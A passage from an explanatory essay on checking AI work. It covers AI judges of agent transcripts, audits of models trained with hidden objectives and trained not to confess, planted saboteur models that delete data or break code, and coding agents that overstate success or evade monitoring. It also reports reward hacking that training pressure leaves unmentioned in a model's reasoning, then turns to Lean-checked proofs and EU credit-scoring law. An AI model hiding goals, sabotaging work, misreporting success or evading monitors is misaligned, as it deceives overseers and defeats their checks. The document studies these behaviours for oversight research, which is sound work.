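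Raising the judge's detection rate to 98% would barely help, since only 17% of its flags would be right. Cutting its false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise that figure to 45%. METR likewise found that its judges had a lot of room for improvement where people could tolerate very few false alarms.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI systems find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. The best systems found about 30% of the errors in early 2025, about 83% by February 2026, and 99% in July, when OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol performed best. But the 99% figure applies to papers with a single error and doesn't account for false alarms, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested with an older model.

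The company could also have a second judge look at the flagged transcripts. If the second judge had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would confirm 640 of the 800 true flags and only about 250 of the false ones. Then 72% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the company would miss 360 bad transcripts instead of 200. The improvement would be smaller if the two judges tended to make the same mistakes.

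Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested aren't suitable where catching nearly every case is very important. The company could catch more of the remaining 200 by lowering the cut-off, but would then have even more false alarms to review.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

They are more optimistic about using AI judges to estimate how common misbehaviour is, because this doesn't require knowing which flags are right. If *p* is the share of transcripts that are bad, then

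flag rate = detection rate × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the judge flags 5.75% of transcripts, so *p* = (0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01. This recovers the true 1%, even though most of the flags were wrong. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

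The correction requires both of the judge's error rates, which can't be calculated from the flags alone. A flag rate of 5.75% could mean that 1% of transcripts are bad and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, or that no transcripts are bad and it wrongly flags 5.75% of them. To measure the error rates, someone has to run the judge on transcripts whose correct labels are already known.

Those labels need to come from an outside check. Suppose a similar AI supplied them and shared two fifths of the judge's false alarms. It would label these as real misbehaviour, and the judge's false-alarm rate would appear to be about 3% instead of 5%. With the same detection rate, the estimate would rise from 1% to about 3.6%.

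Human labels don't solve the problem if there are too few of them. MALT has 1,014 human-reviewed good transcripts. If a judge flags 5% of them, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 3.8% to 6.5%. In the example, the estimated share of bad transcripts would then range from 2.6% to below zero, so the company couldn't tell whether it had a problem.

To get the estimate to within about 0.2 percentage points, the company would need to test the judge on roughly 80,000 transcripts known to be good. It could get the same precision without a judge by having people label 10,000 random transcripts. Hall and Thompson's optimism therefore seems misplaced for misbehaviour this rare, unless judges come to raise far fewer false alarms. It is more reasonable for common misbehaviour, because if 20% of transcripts were bad, the same uncertainty about false alarms would move the estimate by only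 one or two points.

A judge can also track changes over time without such precise labels. If the flag rate rose from 5.75% to 6.5% between two months while the judge's error rates stayed the same, the share of bad transcripts in the example would have risen from 1% to 2%. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate would shift both months' estimates by almost the same amount, so it would largely cancel out when they are compared.

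Sometimes AI judges flag few enough sessions for people to read them all. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used purpose-built AI judges to examine 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. That is around 170 sessions for each behaviour, which a small team could read in full. Reading them would remove the false alarms, but to estimate how many cases the judges had missed, people would also have to read a sample of the sessions the judges had passed. That sample would have to be large because missed cases would be rare.

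Error rates measured on one set of agents may also not hold for the next. Britain's AI Security Institute tested unreleased models and reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI, 2026). The agents in MALT date from 2025 or earlier. If a company applied a detection rate measured on them to agents that hide misbehaviour better, it would underestimate how much misbehaviour there was.

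## Whether AI auditors do better when they can see inside the model

The AI systems that investigated the Hugging Face attack and scored METR's transcripts worked only from records of what agents had done and written. An auditor with inside access can also examine a model's activations. If auditing agents find more faults when they are told what the activations mean, then AI auditing still depends on explanation, even though a machine now reads it. If they do just as well without being told, that would lend some support to the argument for doing without explanations.

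Testing this requires models with known flaws. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model, usually train the model not to reveal it, and ask an auditor to find it. They can then check the auditor's findings against a known answer, which the Hugging Face investigators did not have.

### Planting a flaw

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes such a game with people as the auditors. Researchers taught a model about errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. Three of four teams discovered this hidden goal. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had neither, so the game doesn't show how much of their success came from looking inside the model.

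Later that year, Anthropic gave the same challenge to an AI agent in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use tools that read activations. In one demonstration, such a tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

A single investigation found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent pool the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. Much of the difficulty was probably in recognising the right answer among the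 wrong ones.

Anthropic concluded that the tools for reading activations and searching the training data were "key to winning" the game. The result may not hold elsewhere, because the game involved one model with one flaw and the researchers had also used it to develop the agent. Another Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations with a model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

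### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they used two training methods, one based on conversations that demonstrated it and the other on invented documents that described it.

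Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to confess, using either a lighter method or a stricter one that also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting each and two ways of hiding it, this produced 56 models. They report that models trained on documents revealed their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this second stage, and on about 2% after the stricter method.

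The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most versions of the test it had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation it listed ten guesses, and another language model, which had the right answer, decided whether any guess matched. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the audited model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied text openings, the audited model continued each one, and the auditor received the results. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of those runs it never used the technique. The gain therefore came mainly from the tool supplying many different inputs.

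The five tools that used the model's internals had mixed results:

| How researchers planted and hid the behaviour | Average effect of the inside tools on success |
|---|---|
| Documents, lighter training against confession | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, lighter training against confession | +0.9 points |
| Documents, stricter training against confession | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stricter training against confession | −3.8 points |

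The four groups are the same size, so the average effect across all the models is almost exactly zero. That average slightly understates how well most of the inside tools did, because one was much worse than the rest. It altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which wasted the auditor's time, and success fell to 22.3%. By a rough calculation, the other four tools averaged about 39%, slightly better than chat alone but far below 58%.

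Tools for looking inside the model made a large difference in some cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, the auditor succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into simpler parts, raised this to 8 by showing the auditor parts associated with AI governance, which prompted it to ask about policy. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, raised it to 14. But the auditor succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used a helper model to try many inputs.

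None of the inside tools helped with a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The successful method was to have the model write messages as if it were the user. In these messages the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor followed that clue to find the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

Sometimes a tool supplied the right evidence, but the auditor didn't understand it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues found the same weakness with evidence from conversations, so it isn't limited to tools that look inside the model. They expect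 it may shrink as auditing agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available at the time.

The experiment may also have favoured the tools that look inside the model. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of its activations, whereas a flaw that emerges during ordinary training could be more spread out. The tools did worst on the models trained most strictly against confessing, which is discouraging because an auditor would most want to look inside a model that hides its faults.

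The auditors that Goyal and colleagues trained did detect a language model's lies better with access to activations from an inner layer. But they worked directly on the activations, while AuditBench's auditor mostly read other programs' translations of them. Both results could be right if activations contain useful information that the translations omit or that the auditor fails to use.

### Explanations that one AI writes and another marks

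Much of this translation depends on AI too. An activation is a list of thousands of numbers with no labels. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses the list as a combination of a few *features* from a large stock, and ideally each feature responds to one recognisable thing. There are usually far too many features for people to label, so researchers use *automated interpretability*, which has four steps:

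1. A program runs a large amount of text through the model and records how strongly each feature responds to each piece.
2. A second model, the explainer, reads the passages that activated a feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. A third model, the scorer, gets the description and some new passages, but not the recorded responses. It predicts which passages, or which words in them, will activate the feature. The explainer and the scorer can be copies of the same model.
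4. A program compares the predictions with the recorded responses. The better they match, the higher the description scores.

The last step is an outside check because the responses are measurements. This gives the scorer a better basis for its score than a judge has when grading chat answers, but the score still depends on which passages researchers choose.

Suppose a feature responds only to text about regulating AI, and the explainer describes it as "government regulation". The scorer sees 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't. If the inactive passages are recipes and football reports, the scorer can sort all 100 correctly. If 25 of the inactive passages are about banking or food regulation, it will wrongly mark those as active and get only 75 right. Only the second test reveals that the description is too broad. An auditor looking for a bias about AI regulation would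 need a narrower description, such as "AI regulation".

The score also depends on the scorer's ability as well as the description's quality, so a poor scorer can make a good description look bad. A description that would mislead a human reader can score well when the explainer and scorer are similar models, because the scorer may understand a vague phrase as the explainer meant it while a person would take it to mean something else.

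A high score also doesn't show that a feature affects what the model does. A feature could respond reliably to legal language without influencing any of the model's answers. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found, in a related setting, that reconstructing a model's activations more accurately did not necessarily reconstruct its behaviour more accurately.

In AuditBench, another language model filtered the sparse autoencoder's output before the auditor read it, removing the positions in the text where the features didn't seem to share a theme. The other tools also depend on language models, since an activation oracle is itself a language model whose answers someone has to check. An auditor that uses these explanations therefore relies on other AI assessors, which is part of the wider problem of circularity.

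### Behaviour that nobody planted

One way to judge an explanation of a model's behaviour is by whether it helps predict what the model will do when something changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which uses tools for reading activations in its safety assessments.

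The researchers first ran an automated search for odd behaviour in real conversations. In one example, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain code in which `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. An auditing agent tried to find out why by editing the prompt and running it again. When it renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of following the arithmetic.

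This is the same method as the paired loan applications, except that an AI chose which change to try. A complete investigation typically took 5 to 15 experiments and cost $1 to $2. It produced an explanation without access to the model's internals.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the experiments to test whether seeing inside the model helps. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15 points. In some versions of the test, Opus could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, up to five times. It wasn't allowed to run the edited prompt, since that would have revealed the answer.

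None of the tools improved Opus's predictions. The result was the same for two audited models, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Opus as the auditor. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help. A weak auditor could explain AuditBench's disappointing results, but is much less likely to explain these.

The tools changed some predictions. For the random-number code, one of them described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped Opus identify the misleading names as the cause. But in other cases the tools missed the relevant fact or suggested something false, which offset these successes. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt and the behaviour in question, which Opus could already see in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. A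 language model that checked one tool's descriptions found an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed a behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for evidence about a model's internal state that no other method can provide. They note that most of the behaviours they studied were simple mistakes or odd creative choices, whereas safety assessments deal with more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. The tools may be better at detecting that kind of behaviour. Safety assessments also tend to include claims about what a model knew, such as that it knew its code was concealing misbehaviour, and this experiment didn't test such claims directly.

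But claims about causes often imply a prediction. If a tool suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission, this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it when it thought doing so was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend treating such claims as suggestive until someone tests them with an experiment. They also note that most of Anthropic's published case studies don't report what an auditor could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers can't tell how much the tools for looking inside the model added.

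*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, published two months later, is more favourable. It argues that activations can reveal which internal states carry the effect of a change through to the model's text, even if they don't improve predictions of whether the change will have an effect. That is more useful to an engineer trying to repair a fault than to an auditor who needs to know whether one exists. The study covered only one setting and one kind of change.

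These experiments also need AI assessors. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used the same procedure on a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 chose each behaviour and wrote a yes-or-no question to define it, an agent running on Opus edited the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question for every response. Opus then scored each investigation from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 8. But a person can check these judgements more easily than a description of an activation, because the edited prompt and the model's response are in plain language.

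### What a human reader added

Sometimes an auditing agent already has the evidence it needs. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless models. An auditing agent tested all five in a wide range of simulated situations. One of the researchers then had two hours to decide from the agent's reports and transcripts which models were saboteurs.

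The researcher identified all five correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear examples of sabotage by the other two and almost always described them correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other strange behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

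Catching these models didn't require reading their activations, but they were easy to catch because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide what they were doing. In one transcript, a model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The audit also involved only five models and one professional human auditor.

People may not check an AI auditor's work closely. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without help from AI agents. The agents' help raised the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. But when an agent assessed a response or drafted a report, people often accepted its work with few changes, so their review may add little to the AI's verdict. Specialists the researchers interviewed wanted the auditing agents to be evaluated too.

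### How far auditors can rely on written reasoning

A model's written reasoning seems to offer auditors an explanation without requiring them to interpret activations. Its value depends on whether it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what led the model to its answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models the same question with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An auditor who relied on Claude's written reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's influence in three cases out of four.

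In a second test, the researchers trained models in settings where choosing a wrong answer could earn a high score. The models learned to do this almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Both models are now old, and a planted hint is an unusual reason for an answer, so these percentages may not apply to ordinary work with current models.

Gains in tests with planted hints may not generalise. Karvonen and colleagues cite Hase and Potts (2026) on a method that performed 35 percentage points better in such tests but only 2 points better on more general questions. In their own search, which used no planted hints, Karvonen and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary conversations, and many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the full written reasoning. But they selected for unexpected behaviour, so their search can't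 show how common the problem is.

Training may make models better at explaining themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour, and the models also improved at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answer, a task they hadn't been trained on. Results were weaker and more mixed when models were trained to write open-ended explanations, which would be more useful to an auditor because they could point to a cause that nobody had thought to test.

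Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training that puts direct pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Google analysed a small existing training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

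The last two figures measure different things, since a model can mention a hack in fewer words. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the figures would be:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |

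An auditor who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a 10% fall, while the true number of hacks rose by a quarter. An auditor who counted hacking-related words would have reported a much larger fall. The reasoning was still useful, because it mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks even at the end of training.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model mention them less, although we can't tell from one small run how large the effect would be in another model.

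If a model's written reasoning mentions few hacks, an outside auditor who sees only that reasoning can't tell whether the model rarely hacks or whether training has discouraged it from mentioning hacks. The developer's training records or a separate check of the model's solutions would help. Google was able to estimate how many hacks went unmentioned, but only because it could recognise hacks in the solutions themselves.

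## Proofs written by AI and checked by a small program

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly than Google could check its model's solutions. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language, and a small conventional program can check every step. People can then rely on the theorem even if no one understands how the AI produced the proof, so this is the strongest case for trusting a system's output without explaining the system.

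Software for writing and checking such proofs is called a *proof assistant*. Anthropic, OpenAI and the company Axiom Math all use one named Lean. A Lean file contains definitions, a theorem stated in terms of those definitions, and a proof. A small program called the *kernel* checks the proof against fixed logical rules. Lean needs every step, including the obvious ones that proofs written for people skip, so mathematicians expected to spend years formalising a long proof.

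### A one-line proof

The encyclopaedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a very simple theorem as an example: if two statements are both true, they are also both true in the opposite order. In Lean, it can look like this:

`theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩`

The first brackets introduce A and B as any two statements. The part between the next colon and `:=` is the theorem, "if A and B, then B and A". The part after `:=` is the proof.

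Lean treats a proof of "A and B" as a pair containing a proof of A followed by a proof of B. A proof of an "if–then" statement is a procedure that turns a proof of the first part into a proof of the second. The procedure here takes the pair ⟨a, b⟩ and returns ⟨b, a⟩. The result must be a proof of B followed by a proof of A, so the kernel checks that b proves B and a proves A, then accepts the theorem. If the procedure returned ⟨a, b⟩ instead, Lean would reject it, because the first item must prove B and a proves A.

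The same article also proves the theorem with the single word `grind`, which tells a search program to find a proof. Nobody has to trust the search program, because the kernel checks whatever it finds. An AI system can take the search program's place. In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) write that Lean suits AI-assisted mathematics because it separates a small trusted kernel from untrusted proofs.

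### Thirteen million lines about Fermat

Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair. In August 2026, dozens of agents running on Anthropic's Claude wrote a complete proof in Lean in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

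The agents made mistakes, including when they reviewed each other's work. On the last day, one agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma, a smaller theorem meant as a step in the proof. It had relied on an argument for one case, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating that case. When an AI judge approves a wrong chat answer, the error goes through, but here the worst outcome was wasted effort, because the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove the lemma.

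The kernel also checks each proof separately, so the AI's success rate doesn't matter. Anthropic reports that people produced 621 incorrect proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year after a German prize for proving it was announced in 1908. If an AI system wrote 621 bad Lean proofs and then one that the kernel accepted, the earlier failures would be no reason to doubt the last proof. An AI judge's 85% agreement with experts doesn't provide that assurance about any single answer.

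### What people still have to trust

Trust in the theorem still depends on the kernel, the axioms and the match between the formal statement and the intended one.

The kernel is software and can contain errors. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible even if the AI means no harm, because a system trained to get proofs accepted might learn to exploit an error in the kernel, much as the agents in METR's transcripts cheated on their tasks.

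Such errors do occur. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a July fix for one that let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), from the same reference, describes fixes two months later for three more, which the developers had found with the help of AI. A good defence is to check the proof with a second kernel written by someone else, since the two are less likely to share an error. Anthropic did this for Fermat's Last Theorem. The defence is not complete, because one proof could exploit a different error in each kernel.

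Axioms are the assumptions that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard ones, and a user can print a list of all the axioms a theorem depends on. The placeholder for a missing step in an unfinished proof counts as an extra axiom, so it also appears on the list. The list matters because a bogus proof can still get Lean's ordinary check marks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) gives a short example, which depended on a fourth axiom. Anthropic's proof uses only the standard three.

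The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous. The technical guide *Adversarial inputs* warns that someone could even introduce one deliberately, for instance by redefining a basic term that no referee will look at.

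For Fermat's Last Theorem this risk is small. The statement is one line of ordinary arithmetic, and Anthropic also used it to derive the version in Mathlib, Lean's main community library. A strange definition somewhere in the 13 million lines can't weaken a final statement that doesn't use it.

### A theorem with a 5,600-line statement

The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. Finite groups describe symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks unchanged, and simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups: several infinite families and 26 exceptions. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a Lean proof of 43.1 million lines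 in 24 days.

The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, because if a faulty definition left a real simple group off the list, the theorem would be false and the kernel should reject every proof. But a definition loose enough to include extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof wouldn't expose it and someone still needs to read the definitions.

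The formalisation also exposed problems in the human proof. Most were minor, such as typing errors, wrong table entries and missing assumptions, but 34 were more significant. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

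*Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, examines how trust and consensus among mathematicians also played a part in the original classification. The mathematicians were right about the theorem, but part of the argument they relied on was faulty. A kernel checks each step regardless of how plausible experts find it.

### A counterexample found by Claude

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a result by Claude that answers an old question about operators, which are rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every operator keeps the points of at least one line on that line. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a kind of space important in physics, similarly preserves some closed subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed one that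 does not.

Experts had struggled with the invariant subspace problem. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts how Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, then withdrew it after a gap came to light within days. Claude's paper is only five pages long and comes with a Lean proof. According to Anthropic's files, no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper.

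Outsiders soon made that comparison in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). They traced the terms in the Lean statement back to their definitions and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the wider class of spaces for which mathematicians had found counterexamples in the 1980s. Three separate kernels accepted the proof. The auditors also removed the word "closed", which makes the statement false, and the proof then failed.

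The result also contradicts a 2023 paper in which the mathematician Per Enflo argued that every such operator preserves a smaller closed part. Enflo's argument must therefore contain an error, but the Lean proof doesn't show where it is.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

A Lean proof can establish a theorem without giving people much insight into it. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the first drawback Claude listed was "Not readable as mathematics." Anthropic published the code without comments, and about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file. The proof also establishes several famous theorems only in the limited form it needs.

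The usual remedy is to publish a readable paper alongside the Lean code, but the kernel doesn't check the paper. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When the model was asked to put the argument into Lean, it corrected the mistake and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the new proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

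Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper is stronger than its counterpart in Lean. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and the mismatch doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked. Buzzard describes a larger gap in another OpenAI release, where the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. A readable paper may therefore describe a different argument from the one that produced the result, which is the same weakness that Rudin sees in explanations added to an opaque model afterwards.

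Many mathematicians want more than a correct result. In *A partial digestion of the HRT counterexample*, Tao (2026) works through a result that four mathematicians reached with AI assistance. The HRT conjecture was that a finite number of copies of a suitable function, shifted in time and frequency and scaled, can never cancel out exactly. The counterexample uses twelve copies, and Tao points out that eleven of the twelve shifts lie on a regular grid. An earlier theorem rules out cancellation when all the shifts do, so the counterexample is only just outside the cases mathematicians had already excluded. Someone who learned only that the conjecture was false wouldn't know this. Tao praises the four mathematicians for writing the final arguments by hand and including a readable overview.

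Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports on the reaction to another AI result, which settled a problem from 1939. Others had verified it by the next morning, but the article questions what such a result is worth if people can't understand how the AI solved it. Mathematicians mostly need to understand why the answer is correct, rather than how the AI found it, and they can do that by studying the proof. For example, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step account of Claude's operator within days, and readers can follow it without knowing anything about Claude's activations.

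For other purposes, correctness is enough. A mathematician who needs a theorem as one step in another proof can use it without understanding why it is true, provided it is stated correctly. Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, and that they could reduce referees' work and root out errors in published mathematics. Anthropic thinks formal proofs may be the only feasible way to keep up with the volume of AI-generated mathematics, though it doesn't want them to replace readable explanations. Mathlib, however, requires contributors to understand any AI-written content they submit.

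### Why medical advice and hiring are different

Lean can replace trust in the AI because people can state exactly what counts as success before the work begins. The proof contains everything needed to check it, and the rules are the same for every proof. Others can repeat the check, although Buzzard needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to do so for Fermat's Last Theorem. A wrong rejection does little harm because the AI can fill in the missing step and try again.

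The kernel is also a program whose rules people wrote and can inspect, not an AI judge. The case therefore strongly supports the claim that people can rely on an opaque system's output without explaining the system, but it gives much less support to the claim that another opaque system can check that output.

Medical advice has no formal definition of success. Whether an answer is appropriate depends on facts about the patient that the conversation may not contain. The two clinicians who graded Afrasyab's medical answers agreed only moderately. A proof assistant could prove that a dosing program never exceeds a set limit, but only medical evidence can show whether that limit is safe.

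Employers also disagree about what makes someone the best candidate, and they learn how well a person does the job only if they hire them. An applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects may not get another chance. A proof could establish that the program never uses an applicant's sex, but not that it chooses good employees or that it doesn't disadvantage women by penalising career breaks.

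## Credit scoring and the right to be given reasons

An applicant whom a computer wrongly rejects can't easily challenge the decision without knowing the reasons. EU law gives people a right to those reasons when a decision is fully automated. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a credit check. The ruling helps to show whether a company could replace an explanation with proof that its scoring system works well.

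### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), which had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to tell her how its system had used her data. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough.

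In 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK. D&B had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The court considered this too little for her to understand the result. The ruling became final, but D&B told her nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had done enough, so CK challenged that decision in court.

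The Vienna court that heard this second case noticed that the score D&B had sent CK showed very good credit, even though the phone operator had refused her for poor credit. The court appointed an expert, who thought D&B should disclose at least the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought D&B should also provide a list of scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

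The Vienna court then asked the CJEU how much D&B had to reveal under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

### Why the credit agency had to explain

The right to be given reasons applies at least to decisions that are fully automated and seriously affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU rejected the argument that a credit agency only supplies a score while the lender or phone operator makes the decision. A consumer had been refused credit because of a SCHUFA score and wanted to know how the agency had calculated it.

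The CJEU ruled that calculating a score automatically is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. The lawyer Ruth Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the GDPR's duties on automated decisions therefore fall on the credit agency, not just on the lender. Otherwise a refused customer could face a lender that doesn't know how the score works and an agency that says it made no decision.

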